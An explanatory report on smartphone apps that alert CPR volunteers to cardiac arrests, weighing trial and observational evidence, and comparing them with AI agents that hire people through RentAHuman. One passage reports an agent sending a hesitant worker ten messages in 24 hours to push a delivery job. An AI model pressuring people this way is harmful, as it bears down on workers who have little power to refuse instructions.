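# Safety lessons for AI agents that send people to emergencies and physical tasks

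## How software sends people to emergencies and tasks

A responder app is a smartphone system that alerts nearby volunteers to an emergency, usually a suspected cardiac arrest, so that someone can start treatment before the ambulance arrives. Ambulance services in Britain, Germany, the United States and elsewhere use these apps. Since early 2026, AI agents have also been sending people on physical errands. These agents are programs built on language models that can plan and operate other software, and they can find a person online, give them instructions and pay them. A dispatching agent is an AI system that selects, instructs or pays people to act in the physical world.

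Three terms apply to both. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a responder app or deploys a dispatching agent. The requester is the person or program that asks for the task. The responder is the person who goes, paid or unpaid.

Responder apps and marketplaces where AI agents hire people also follow much the same steps. Someone asks for help. A person or a program then decides whether to send anybody, chooses whom, tells them where to go and what to do, and later learns how it went. Medical researchers have studied responder apps at most of these steps. The marketplaces are less than a year old, and early research on them mostly counts and classifies job listings. How far findings about the apps apply to the marketplaces depends on how similar the two are.

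### Cardiac arrest and the wait for an ambulance

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The patient collapses within seconds, and lasting brain damage begins within minutes. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means chest compressions with or without rescue breaths, keeps some blood moving but seldom restarts the heart by itself. Many patients also need a defibrillator, a portable device that can restore a normal heart rhythm with an electric shock. Automated external defibrillators (AEDs), the models kept in stations and offices, analyse the rhythm and give spoken instructions, so an untrained person can use one.

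German ambulances take around nine minutes on average to arrive, and bystanders give CPR before then in only about 40% of cardiac arrests, according to *The impact of smartphone-dispatched CPR-trained volunteers on OHCA outcomes*, a study of the responder app in Aachen (OHCA stands for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest). CPR from people who do not train regularly also tends to work less well than CPR from professionals. Nearly 70% of cardiac arrests happen at home, according to PulsePoint's *Responder Types and Features*, a guide to an American responder app. Homes have few passers-by who could help and rarely have a defibrillator.

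International guidelines now recommend summoning trained people nearby to fill this gap, although the evidence that this saves lives is not clear-cut.

### One emergency in Freiburg

Germany has responder apps in 209 regions, according to *Reasons why smartphone-alerted first responders abort missions*, a study of the Munich system. *Motivational aspects among MEDical Students to Participate as first ResPONDer* describes Region of Lifesavers as the largest of these apps. It has operated since 2018 in and around Freiburg, an area of about 490,000 people. Ganter, Ruf and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Psychological impact on first responders dispatched to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a survey that found little stress among its responders.

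Suppose a man collapses in his flat and his wife calls the emergency number. The dispatcher sends an ambulance under a keyword that describes the problem. If the keyword is "unconscious" or "resuscitation", the app activates automatically. (An activation is the decision to send alerts for one incident.) The dispatcher can still stop it, for example if the scene sounds dangerous. The app does not activate for care homes or healthcare facilities.

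The dispatch centre's computer sends the app's server the coordinates of the emergency and the estimated arrival time of the first rescue vehicle. The server checks where registered responders are and sends a pre-alert. Each responder replies to say whether they can come, how they would travel, and whether they have a defibrillator with them. This extra step takes a little time, but many people often answer, and the operator wants only the few who can get there fastest. The server then works out a route for each of them, based on their means of transport and current traffic.

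At most four people get a job:

- The two with the earliest expected arrival go straight to the patient and start basic life support.
- If nobody has reported carrying a defibrillator, the third goes to the nearest public one first.
- The fourth helps the ambulance crew or looks after the relatives.

Afterwards each responder fills in a short report in the app, and the operator uses these reports for quality control and research. Responders can also request a debriefing at any time.

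Much of the work happens before any emergency. Only people with a first-responder certificate or equivalent medical training may register, and regional managers check the certificates. The operator gives each registered responder protective equipment and a bag valve mask, a hand-squeezed device for giving breaths. German statutory accident insurance generally covers responders while they help.

Between October 2023 and January 2024, 773 responders accepted an alert, and 648 of them filed a report. Of those, 405 (63%) wrote that they had arrived before the ambulance. These figures are self-reported, and one in six responders sent no report, but they give a fair idea of how often responders arrive first. Even with live positions and computed routes, more than a third of those who reported did not arrive before the ambulance.

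### Alerting and dispatching

Alerting a volunteer means telling them about an incident and letting them decide whether to go. They may accept, decline or never see the message. People who are dispatched go under orders, like a fire crew on shift. Region of Lifesavers assigns people fairly specific jobs, but only after they have agreed to come.

The PulsePoint app alerts both professional responders and volunteers. Firefighters and paramedics on duty can receive notifications for every incident assigned to their station or vehicle. When they go off duty, those notifications stop, and they get alerts about nearby cardiac arrests, as volunteers do.

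The British system GoodSAM has given its volunteers more freedom than the German one. When a London call handler's code indicates a current or imminent cardiac arrest, the ambulance service's computer triggers the alert. *Identifying and overcoming barriers to automated external defibrillator use*, a study of the London volunteers, reports that responders within 300 metres heard a siren on their phones and saw the address, a route and the nearby defibrillators. They chose whether to fetch a defibrillator or run straight to the patient, without instruction from the app.

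GoodSAM responders accepted 19% of alerts in July 2018. An operator that can't require people to go has to plan for most of them not coming, and the default settings now listed on GoodSAM's site reflect this. The software looks for three responders within 500 metres, gives each two minutes to accept, and then passes the alert to the next nearest person.

### How an AI agent hires a person on RentAHuman

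RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes three ways to request work on the site. A person can post a task in a web browser. A program can use the site's API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another. Or an AI agent can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The agent can then call functions to search for a worker or post a job while it is doing other work.

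According to the platform's documentation for this connection, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent first needs an account. It can link itself to a human operator with a pairing code, or register without an operator by giving a name and an email address. It can then search profiles by skill and hourly rate and read reviews of a worker.

The agent can hire a worker by messaging them and agreeing terms. It can also post a "bounty", a public listing with a description, a price and 1 to 500 places, and choose among the people who apply. Or it can rent a named person, which creates the listing and assigns the worker in one step. The requester writes the instructions as free text. One example in the documentation offers $35 for collecting a package from a post office, and gives a street address, a package number and a note that the worker needs valid identification.

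Payment runs through escrow, meaning a third party holds the money until the work is done. On a standard account, the agent receives a link to a card-payment page, and the money goes into escrow before the job starts. The payment page matters for oversight because a human may see there what the agent is about to do. Business accounts on the "enterprise" plan skip this page and pay after completion.

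The worker does the task and sends proof, often a photo. The requester, human or agent, compares the proof with the instructions and releases the money. If the requester does nothing, the platform automatically pays the worker after a delay. In the documentation's example, this happens two days after the deadline. A requester who is unhappy with the work can open a dispute, which freezes the money until the platform's staff decide.

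### The platform's size and state

RentAHuman has hundreds of thousands of workers but few tasks. Becher reported more than 590,000 registered workers in March 2026. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary from July, cited the platform's own count of 776,000, and RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. So most people joined in the first weeks, and growth has since slowed a lot.

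The number of tasks is less certain. Becher also reported 11,300 active bounties, but that figure probably counts places for workers rather than separate jobs. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected every publicly visible listing on 20 February, they found 303, while the homepage figure was 12,049. The 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places in total, because a single request to follow a social media account could have room for hundreds of workers. Those listings had received 50,953 applications. According to Tani, workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March.

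It is also unclear how many of the requesters are AI agents. About a third of the February listings came through the API or MCP, but people can use those channels too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found 676 labeled "human" and only 72 labeled as from an agent or bot. Those labels are weak evidence, because 300 of the 303 listings in the February data were labeled "human", including every one that came through the API or MCP. The best available description is probably Liteplo's own, in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an October report that calls the platform's success symbolic so far. He said that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents".

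Only 48.5% of the 779 May listings required action in the physical world, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The jobs that get done are small. In October, for example, a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The company has a team of three, according to its Y Combinator profile, *RentAHuman*, which also mentions data collection for robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

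RentAHuman may not remain the main route. Two rivals, Human Pages and GoHireHumans, were almost empty when YeckehZaare checked them in May and again in August. Older marketplaces are stronger candidates to replace it because they already have large workforces. *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in November that the freelance site Upwork had built its marketplace into leading AI tools. Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance* page lists a connector between the AI assistant Claude and Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people for household jobs.

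### Where the comparison weakens

Four differences limit what responder apps can teach the operator of a dispatching agent.

The first difference is that workers are paid. Volunteers lose nothing by ignoring an alert. Workers on RentAHuman can also ignore an offer, but once they accept one, they get paid only if the requester approves the result or lets the deadline pass. Each task has so many applicants that workers are in a poor position to argue about the instructions. That makes a paid job more like a dispatch than an alert. Agents can add to the pressure. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that when a WIRED reporter hesitated over a $110 flower delivery, the agent that had offered it sent ten messages in 24 hours. But payment may well make workers more likely to turn up than London volunteers, who accepted one in five alerts.

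Responders to a cardiac arrest also know that the request comes from the ambulance service, which sends the alert after a trained call handler has spoken to someone at the scene. A RentAHuman worker may not know whether the requester is a person or a program, or what the task is for. Pérez Colomé found a listing that paid €9 for walking in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did the task even though no reason was given. Some listings are plainly abusive. As JURIST points out, an AI agent also has no legal identity, so it is not obvious who the worker's contract is with.

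Emergency alerts also need to explain less than marketplace tasks do. Volunteers have already practised CPR, so an alert needs to contain little more than an address. Munich's system works even though the dispatch centre can add only a short free-text note and responders can't reply through the app. On a marketplace for any kind of task, the written instructions have to tell workers everything they need to know, including how to stay safe. Findings about distance, timing and routes should therefore carry over to marketplaces more easily than findings about what to tell people.

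The last difference is that responder apps send volunteers in addition to an ambulance, so if every volunteer declines, the patient is no worse off than without the app. An agent often has no backup for the person it hires. This has done little harm so far, partly because little harm results when nobody holds up a sign, and partly because RentAHuman is poorly suited to urgent tasks. It sends each worker at most one notification email every four hours, whereas a GoodSAM alert sounds even on a silenced phone. The lack of backup would matter a great deal if an agent hired a stranger to check on an elderly man who had stopped answering his phone and nobody had also called an ambulance.

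## Does sending volunteers improve outcomes?

Alerting volunteers usually gets more patients CPR before the ambulance arrives, but no randomised trial has shown that it improves survival. Several observational studies have found higher survival rates.

Randomised trials deserve more weight than observational studies. In a randomised trial, volunteers are alerted to a random selection of emergencies. With enough emergencies, those with and without alerts are much alike in everything else, so the alerts are the likely cause of any clear difference in results. An observational study compares emergencies from ordinary operation, and those in which volunteers came may differ in many other ways from those in which nobody did.

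### The HeartRunner trial in Denmark

The strongest evidence comes from HeartRunner, a trial in the Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen. Researchers randomly assigned emergency calls about suspected cardiac arrests to the standard response, either alone or with alerts to volunteers. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) summarized the results when they were released at its congress in August.

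The analysis covered 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers grouped them by whether volunteers would need less than three minutes to reach the patient (up to about 360 metres) or three to nine minutes (up to 1,080 metres). The main outcome was how many patients were alive after 30 days.

| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day survival, volunteers under 3 minutes away | 15% | 17% | 0.42 |
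| 30-day survival, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away | 13% | 14% | 0.43 |
| Bystander CPR, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away | 86% | 75% | below 0.0001 |
| Bystander defibrillation, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away | 14% | 6% | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. A bystander here is anyone who helps before the professionals arrive, including a volunteer alerted by the app.

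The alerts changed what happened before the ambulance came. In the farther group, they cut the number of patients who got no CPR from a bystander from 25 in every 100 to 14. Defibrillation more than doubled. But survival did not improve in either group, and neither did the number of patients whose hearts restarted or who survived with good brain function. The researchers also checked safety, because some of the volunteers had no training, and reported no concerns.

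HeartRunner rules out a large improvement in survival in places like Copenhagen, but it could have missed a small one. The society's summary gives no confidence intervals (the range of effects that fit the data), but the size of the trial allows a rough estimate. With about 1,030 patients in each group and around 14% of them surviving, chance alone can easily shift the difference by three percentage points in either direction. Survival was one to two points lower with alerts, so the data fit anything from about four fewer survivors per 100 patients to about two more. Two more would be well worth having, given how little it costs to alert volunteers.

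### Trials that measured CPR and defibrillator use

In a trial of the American app PulsePoint, whose results came out in November 2026, alerts did not significantly increase CPR or defibrillator use by bystanders, according to ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026). Researchers in British Columbia and in Columbus, Ohio, randomly assigned 17,547 emergency calls between June 2021 and March 2026. The main analysis included only 355 of them (about 2%), 178 with alerts and 177 without.

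So few cases counted because the software had to assign each call to a trial group before anyone knew what was wrong with the patient. Brooks, Tallon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* that researchers later checked the calls against registries of cardiac arrests. The researchers kept a case only if paramedics had treated a cardiac arrest in a public place and at least one PulsePoint user had been within 400 metres. They excluded arrests caused by injury, arrests at dangerous scenes or in nursing homes, and arrests in which the patient collapsed in front of paramedics.

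The trial was too small to settle whether this result really contradicts HeartRunner. The researchers first wanted 522 patients, but lowered the target to 340 because recruitment was slow and money was limited. The full protocol, *Evaluating the PulsePoint Mobile Device Application to Increase Bystander Resuscitation* (Brooks, Tallon and colleagues, 2025), shows that they chose 340 to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, assuming that half the patients would get CPR without alerts. If that assumption was right, a trial of this size would miss an 11-point rise like the Danish one nearly half the time. ICT&health adds that bystanders in the two regions already helped relatively often, so the alerts could add less.

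The expectation of a 15-point rise came from a Stockholm trial that Ringh and colleagues published in 2015. Bystanders gave CPR to 62% of patients when the system alerted volunteers and to 48% when it did not. About 9,800 people with CPR training had agreed to be on call, according to Live Science's *CPR Mobile App System Sends Trained Adults to Rescue*. The system sent text messages, ran only in the daytime and did not show volunteers where to find a defibrillator. The trial was the first good evidence that software could bring a trained stranger to a patient in time to give CPR. But the researchers designed it to measure how often bystanders gave CPR, so it was a weak test of whether the alerts improved survival.

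Another Swedish trial, SAMBA, ran from December 2018 to January 2020 and was published in 2022. Whenever the app alerted volunteers within 1.3 kilometres, it told them either to collect the nearest defibrillator or to go straight to the patient and start CPR. The researchers counted the patients to whom any bystander had attached a defibrillator, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies. Telling volunteers to fetch a defibrillator made no significant difference to that number.

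A second summary by 2 Minute Medicine suggests this may be because many volunteers did not follow the instruction and other people at the scene attached many of the defibrillators. It also concludes that the volunteer system increases the use of defibrillators and CPR overall. SAMBA could not have shown this, because the app sent volunteers to both groups.

### Why observational studies look more favourable

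In Victoria, Australia, cardiac arrest patients were 37% more likely to survive until they left hospital if a volunteer arrived before the ambulance, according to *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests* (Delardes, Gregers and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2018 to 2023. In London and the East Midlands, patients were twice as likely to survive when GoodSAM sent an alert as when it did not, according to NIHR Evidence, which summarises British health research. Jonsson, a researcher on a study of five places with volunteer systems, told Scimex that the findings add to the evidence that such technology improves outcomes (*An app that alerts trained volunteers to a nearby cardiac arrest*).

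These effects are large. If alerts had doubled survival in the Danish trial, about 28% of patients would have lived instead of 14%, and the difference would have been obvious.

The English comparison is confounded, because collapsing in a busy place makes both an alert and survival more likely. GoodSAM can send an alert only if a registered user is nearby, and busy places have more users. They also have more passers-by who see the collapse, call an ambulance at once and perhaps start CPR, so patients there have a better chance of surviving even if no volunteer comes.

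A made-up example shows how much differences between patients can distort the comparison. Suppose volunteers have no effect, and 20% of patients survive if someone sees them collapse in a public place, compared with 8% of other patients. If 60% of the patients for whom volunteers were alerted collapsed in public with a witness, about 15% of that group will survive. If only 30% of the patients without an alert collapsed that way, about 12% will survive. Patients with an alert will then seem roughly 30% more likely to survive, even though the alerts had no effect.

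In a 2021 study of a mid-sized American metropolitan area, Smida, Salerno and colleagues found that the PulsePoint app tended to send alerts for cardiac arrests that already had a better outlook. PulsePoint includes the study in its own list of research.

Researchers try to correct for such differences, as Delardes and colleagues did in Victoria, but they can correct only for factors that someone recorded. Ambulance records usually include the patient's age and whether anyone saw the collapse. They are much less reliable on how many minutes passed before someone called, which greatly affects survival.

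The comparison in Victoria also depends on who arrived first, which could bias it in either direction. Volunteers more often arrive first when the ambulance is slow, and patients who wait longer for an ambulance do worse. That would make volunteers look less useful than they are. But volunteers also arrive first when the address is easy to find and the call handler recognises the cardiac arrest quickly. Both of these help the patient anyway, which would make volunteers look more useful than they are. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

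Also, an operator can only choose whether to send an alert. The volunteers may then be asleep, decline or arrive too late. HeartRunner measured the effect of sending alerts, including all the cases in which nobody came. If volunteers caused the whole 37% difference in Victoria, then where 14% of patients survive without their help, about five more would survive for every 100 whom volunteers reached first. If volunteers reached one patient in three first, alerts would save fewer than two patients per 100. HeartRunner was too small to detect an effect of that size.

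The Australian result could therefore be roughly true and still fit the Danish trial, HeartRunner. The English result is much harder to reconcile, because it comes from comparing patients with and without an alert, much as in HeartRunner. Ambulance times don't explain the gap either, since English crews reach 54% of cardiac arrests within seven minutes and Danish ambulances in the trial took around seven. Most of the doubling in England was probably due to confounding.

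Comparing a region before and after it introduces an app has a different weakness, because a launch usually comes with publicity. PulsePoint's *Alachua County’s bystander CPR rates save lives, study finds* (2026) announced that bystander CPR had become significantly more common in this Florida county after PulsePoint went live. In British Columbia and Columbus, the ambulance services and researchers promoted the app through press releases, interviews, social media and CPR training groups. Such publicity may persuade people to learn CPR, or to try it, even if they never receive an alert. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the publicity reaches both groups equally.

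### Why more CPR may not mean more survivors

In its announcement, Alachua County also treats more CPR as equivalent to more lives saved. CPR is a process measure, which records whether people did what the operator wanted, whereas survival is the outcome the patient cares about. Researchers often settle for process measures because detecting a change in them takes far fewer patients.

The PulsePoint researchers used a process measure to forecast an outcome. In the full protocol, they estimated that if the app worked as well as the Stockholm system, the share of Canadians who get CPR after a cardiac arrest in a public place would rise from 50% to 64%, or about 1,200 more patients a year. An earlier Swedish study suggested that bystander CPR saves one life for every ten patients who get it, so they calculated that the app would save 120 lives a year. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies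 on a weak assumption, that CPR from an alerted volunteer, started a few minutes into the emergency, helps as much as CPR from someone who was there when the patient collapsed.

How much a volunteer can add depends on how long before the ambulance they arrive. Before a volunteer can set off, someone has to notice the collapse and call, the call handler has to recognise a cardiac arrest, and the app has to find volunteers, who then have to see the alert and accept it. If the ambulance takes seven minutes and a volunteer needs five minutes to get there after the alert, the volunteer may have a minute or less before the crew arrives with its own defibrillator and drugs.

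Without CPR, a patient's chance of surviving with an intact brain falls by 7% to 10% a minute, and early CPR may slow the decline to as little as 3% a minute, according to *Impact of a 9-1-1-Integrated Mobile App on Bystander CPR*, a study of PulsePoint in an American county. Each minute of CPR would preserve perhaps four to seven percentage points of that chance. In the farther Danish group, alerts brought CPR to 11 more patients in every 100. If each of those 11 got three minutes of CPR before the ambulance came, one or two more of the 100 would survive.

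Even that is probably optimistic. The rates per minute describe patients whose heart rhythm a shock can correct, and many patients no longer have such a rhythm when help arrives. Patients who get no bystander CPR may also be those nobody saw collapse, and it may already be too late for them. Registries also count CPR as given whether it lasted six minutes or 30 seconds, so an app can raise the recorded CPR rate a lot by adding very short periods of CPR.

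Extra defibrillation might add to this. But researchers would need about 5,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a gain of two survivors per 100, and about 19,000 to detect a gain of one, while HeartRunner had about 1,030.

HeartRunner's principal investigator, Fredrik Folke of Copenhagen University Hospital, also attributes the result to fast ambulances. When volunteers have little time before the crew arrives, a defibrillator can't add much. He would like trials in regions with slower ambulances, including rural ones, where volunteers might save more patients.

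This is plausible. Brooks and colleagues note that median response times are about seven minutes in well-run city systems and can exceed 14 in rural areas. A volunteer who arrives after five minutes would have about two minutes alone with the patient in such a city, but nine in a rural area with a 14-minute response. But in the Danish study, volunteers less than three minutes away should have had the longest time before the ambulance came, and survival in that group was 15% with alerts and 17% without. The group was too small for this to be strong evidence against Folke's explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

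Rural areas also have fewer people to alert. A slow ambulance gives a volunteer more time to arrive first, but only if one lives close enough, and an operator would have to recruit a much larger share of the population than in a city. It is reasonable to guess that sending volunteers improves outcomes in these areas, but no trial there has tested it.

The American Heart Association has recommended since 2020 that dispatch systems alert willing bystanders, although an international committee of resuscitation experts rated the evidence at the time as "very low-certainty". The evidence is now better and less encouraging. Alerts still bring more CPR and earlier shocks, they are cheap, and the Danish volunteers did no apparent harm, which is enough reason to keep a responder app running. But an operator in a city with fast ambulances shouldn't expect many fewer deaths.

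### How an operator could test a dispatching agent

The operator of a dispatching agent will have plenty of process measures in the agent's records, such as how many people accepted a task, when they arrived and whether they sent a photo as proof. RentAHuman's count of more than 5,500 completed jobs is another.

For some tasks, such as collecting a parcel, the requester only needs the task to be completed. Other tasks are a means to something else. Suppose an agent sends strangers to check on elderly people who don't answer the phone. It may complete every visit within 20 minutes and still help nobody, if most of those people had left the phone in another room and a neighbour would soon have found the others. Tuning the agent to complete more visits, or to complete them faster, may therefore not help more people.

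To find out whether the visits help, the operator has to know what would have happened without them. The PulsePoint trial shows that software can arrange this even in an emergency, with no extra work for the call handler:

1. The dispatch computer marks a call as a possible cardiac arrest in a public place.
2. PulsePoint's server takes the next entry from a list that a statistician has prepared, which assigns the call to one group or the other.
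3. If the entry says to send alerts, the server sends them as usual. If not, it stops just before sending them.
4. The server records the assignment, and the ambulance goes in either case.

Callers, call handlers and paramedics did not know which group a call belonged to. The investigators saw only the labels "Group A" and "Group B" until the analysis was complete. A dispatching agent already runs on software that decides whether to send somebody, so its operator could quite easily add a similar blinded assignment step.

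Running this kind of experiment ethically is harder. The PulsePoint researchers could withhold alerts because every patient still got an ambulance. If an agent has no such backup, its operator shouldn't leave an old man without help for an experiment. The operator can instead compare two ways of helping, as SAMBA did. For example, the agent could hire a stranger in half the cases and phone the building's caretaker in the other half. In both groups, it would also call emergency services whenever there were signs of danger.

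Patients in cardiac arrest can't consent to a trial, so the ethics boards of three universities waived consent for the PulsePoint study. The board at Ohio State University required the researchers to ask the community first. Of 187 people who answered an online survey in Columbus, 97% called the study important or very important, and fewer than 4% had concerns about the waiver. Telephone surveys of 70 people in Columbus and 30 in British Columbia also found little opposition. The surveys are weak evidence of public support because they were small and the researchers counted "neutral" answers as a form of comfort. Even so, a company would do well to run at least a small survey before it tests an AI agent on the public.

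The operator also needs to measure outcomes the same way in both groups. The PulsePoint researchers used cardiac arrest registries, which collect data on patients whether or not the app sent an alert. An agent's own records are unsuitable because they include a photo from the scene only if the agent sent someone to take it. For visits to elderly people, the operator might phone every household a week later, or use hospital records where the law allows it.

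Sample size is likely to be the main obstacle. The PulsePoint researchers needed almost five years and 17,547 calls to get 355 usable cases, which were still too few to detect a moderate rise in CPR. An operator whose agent sends people on a few hundred serious tasks a year won't be able to detect changes in rare outcomes such as deaths. It could pool its cases with other operators, or measure a more common outcome that still matters to the person in trouble, such as how long they lay on the floor before anyone reached them.

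## Deciding when to summon someone

The operator of a responder app has to decide on each emergency call whether to alert volunteers. A person or an automated system must judge whether the patient is in cardiac arrest, and can make two kinds of error. A false alarm sends volunteers to another kind of incident. A missed alarm means that nobody alerts the volunteers near a patient they could have helped. A looser rule for sending alerts produces fewer missed alarms but more false ones.

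### False alarms

In four American communities, 1,023 of 1,779 PulsePoint activations (57.5%) from 2018 to 2020 were false alarms, in which the patient was not in cardiac arrest (Blackwood, Daya and colleagues, 2023, *Characterization of non-cardiac arrest PulsePoint activations in public and private settings*). Of the other 756 patients, ambulance crews treated 495 for cardiac arrest and found 261 already dead.

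PulsePoint activates when the call handler enters one of the codes that the community has chosen as triggers. Some codes are much better than others at picking out cardiac arrests:

| Code entered by the call handler | Activations | Treated for cardiac arrest | Found dead | Total share in arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not breathing at all | 368 | 185 | 78 | 71% |
| Sudden cardiac arrest (generic) | 1,171 | 286 | 132 | 36% |
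| Unclear whether breathing | 41 | 7 | 7 | 34% |
| Ineffective breathing | 30 | 9 | 0 | 30% |
| Choking, airway partly blocked | 90 | 2 | 0 | 2% |

If the communities had dropped the partial choking code, they would have missed only two cardiac arrests in three years, but they would have avoided only 88 of the 1,023 false alarms. The generic code caused 753 of the false alarms, but dropping it would have meant missing more than half of the real arrests. The better remedy for a code like that is to ask the caller more questions before entering it.

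Results from Western Australia suggest that stricter questions help. In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 calls that call handlers had classified as cardiac arrests, and 320 of the patients (85%) were in arrest. The study included only calls coded as "not breathing" or "breathing uncertain" in which the caller was with the patient. In the American data, the same two codes were right 68% of the time. The callers' exact words were a poor guide, since 22 of the 32 patients whom a caller had at some point described as breathing were in arrest.

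Most of the American false alarms were still medical emergencies, and ambulances took 781 of the 1,023 patients to hospital. (Only 48 had no medical problem, for example because they were asleep.) A volunteer who knows only CPR could do something for some of them:

- **Fainting (163 patients), confusion or drowsiness (159) and seizures (146).** The volunteer can lay an unresponsive patient who is breathing on their side, watch their breathing and start CPR if it stops. Stopping a long seizure takes drugs that volunteers don't carry.
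- **Overdose (133).** Opioids can stop a person's breathing, so rescue breaths help. Crews gave 83 of these patients naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Blackwood and colleagues suggest that trained responders could carry it, along with a bag valve mask.
- **Choking (107).** Many CPR courses also teach how to clear a blocked airway, which needs no equipment. Crews had to do this for only 14 patients, and 16 had recovered before the crew arrived.

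The researchers did not record what volunteers did for these patients, so the benefit is unknown. A volunteer might also give CPR to someone whose heart is still beating. Perera and colleagues consider the harm from this low compared with the benefit to patients in cardiac arrest, so call handlers can reasonably presume cardiac arrest when a patient is unconscious and not breathing normally.

### Missed alarms

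In the Capital Region of Denmark, call handlers alerted volunteers for only 2,486 of 4,320 eligible cardiac arrests (57.5%) between September 2017 and December 2023, according to *Underutilized Potential of a Nationwide Community First Responder System* (Shahriari, Kjærulf and colleagues, 2025). Call handlers have to activate the system themselves, and they differed a lot in how often they did, with the middle half ranging from 48% to 68%.

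The true share of missed alarms is higher, because the researchers counted only arrests that the call handler had recognised. Arrests are hard to recognise because about a quarter of patients gasp or gurgle after their heart has stopped, and callers may take these sounds for breathing. The sounds account for up to half of all missed cardiac arrests, according to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* In 2018 and 2019, call handlers in Copenhagen recognised about 78% of cardiac arrests. If they alerted volunteers to 57.5% of those, volunteers received alerts for only about 45% of the arrests they could have attended.

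Some of the decisions not to activate the system were probably sensible. Call handlers used it more often when the ambulance was far away and when the patient was at home. In *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Fredrik Folke, the study's senior author, says a call handler may leave volunteers out if an ambulance is already close, or if bystanders are giving CPR and have a defibrillator. The data do not include these details, but such circumstances can hardly explain why some call handlers activated the system so much more often than others in the same control room.

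Call handlers also activated the volunteer system less often for women over 80 (45.5%) than for men over 80 (59.3%). The researchers suspect that call handlers recognise cardiac arrest later in women, who more often have shortness of breath than chest pain before they collapse. By the time they recognise it, the ambulance may be almost there. The team is now listening to recorded calls to test this explanation.

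The ambulance service has since made the activation button easier to reach during a call, and the researchers have gone through the results with the staff. Folke said that activations have become more frequent, but gave no figures. The change to the button may have helped, which suggests that some missed alarms had little to do with medical judgement and happened because call handlers were busy and alerting volunteers was an extra task.

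### Manual and automatic activation

Other operators have removed this extra step. In Berlin, the app KATRETTER activates automatically when the call handler's answers produce one of a set of codes, as Pommerenke, Poloczek and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automated and app-based activation of first responders for prehospital cardiac arrest*. It did so 16,505 times in its first two years, with no extra work for the call handlers. Freiburg's system also activates automatically, but the dispatcher can stop it.

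Automatic activation still depends on human judgement, because a call handler has to question the caller and enter the answers. If call handlers recognise cardiac arrests later in women, the system will also alert volunteers later for women. But call handlers who suspect a cardiac arrest no longer have to decide separately to call for volunteers, a step they may forget or hesitate to take.

That second decision doesn't seem to prevent many false alarms. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early study of the Danish system, 438 of 819 manual activations (53%) were for confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 42% of automatic activations in the four American communities. The comparison is rough because the two systems cover different populations and use different criteria. Still, a gain of 11 percentage points is small if it means missing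 two in five recognised arrests.

Freiburg's system, which sends volunteers automatically unless somebody stops it, is therefore probably the best arrangement for cardiac arrest. Unlike a manual system, it still sends help when call handlers are too busy to do anything. It may send volunteers who aren't needed, but a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed cardiac arrest.

The operator of a dispatching agent should make the same comparison for each kind of task, and will often reach the opposite answer. Sending a paid stranger into someone's home on a mistaken suspicion can frighten or endanger people, and most such tasks can wait ten minutes, so a human should have to approve the request before the agent sends it. An automatic start with a stop button suits tasks where delay is dangerous and a wasted trip does little harm, but only if someone is actually watching.

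Nearly all responder apps rely on an emergency call centre to filter requests. *Smartphone-based alert of community first responders* (Marks, Metelmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 35 systems in 19 countries and found only four that can send alerts without one. One of these, in Greece, lets people send an alert for anything they feel they need help with. This is closer to how an AI agent requests work on RentAHuman, and it gives much less protection against mistaken or malicious requests.

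### AI that listens to emergency calls

Call handlers miss some cardiac arrests, so researchers have tried to help them with AI. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the first randomised trial, which ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A machine learning model analysed calls and estimated every second how likely a cardiac arrest was. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. It showed a warning on the call handler's screen in one group and only recorded the warning in the other.

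Call handlers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests with the model's warnings and 90.5% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain, and they were no faster with the warnings. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model identified 85% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the call handlers, and its warnings came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

The trial had little room to show an improvement because it could include only arrests that the model had flagged, and call handlers already recognised nine in ten of those without help. But they also ignored correct warnings, and would have caught the remaining 22 arrests in the first group if they had acted on every warning.

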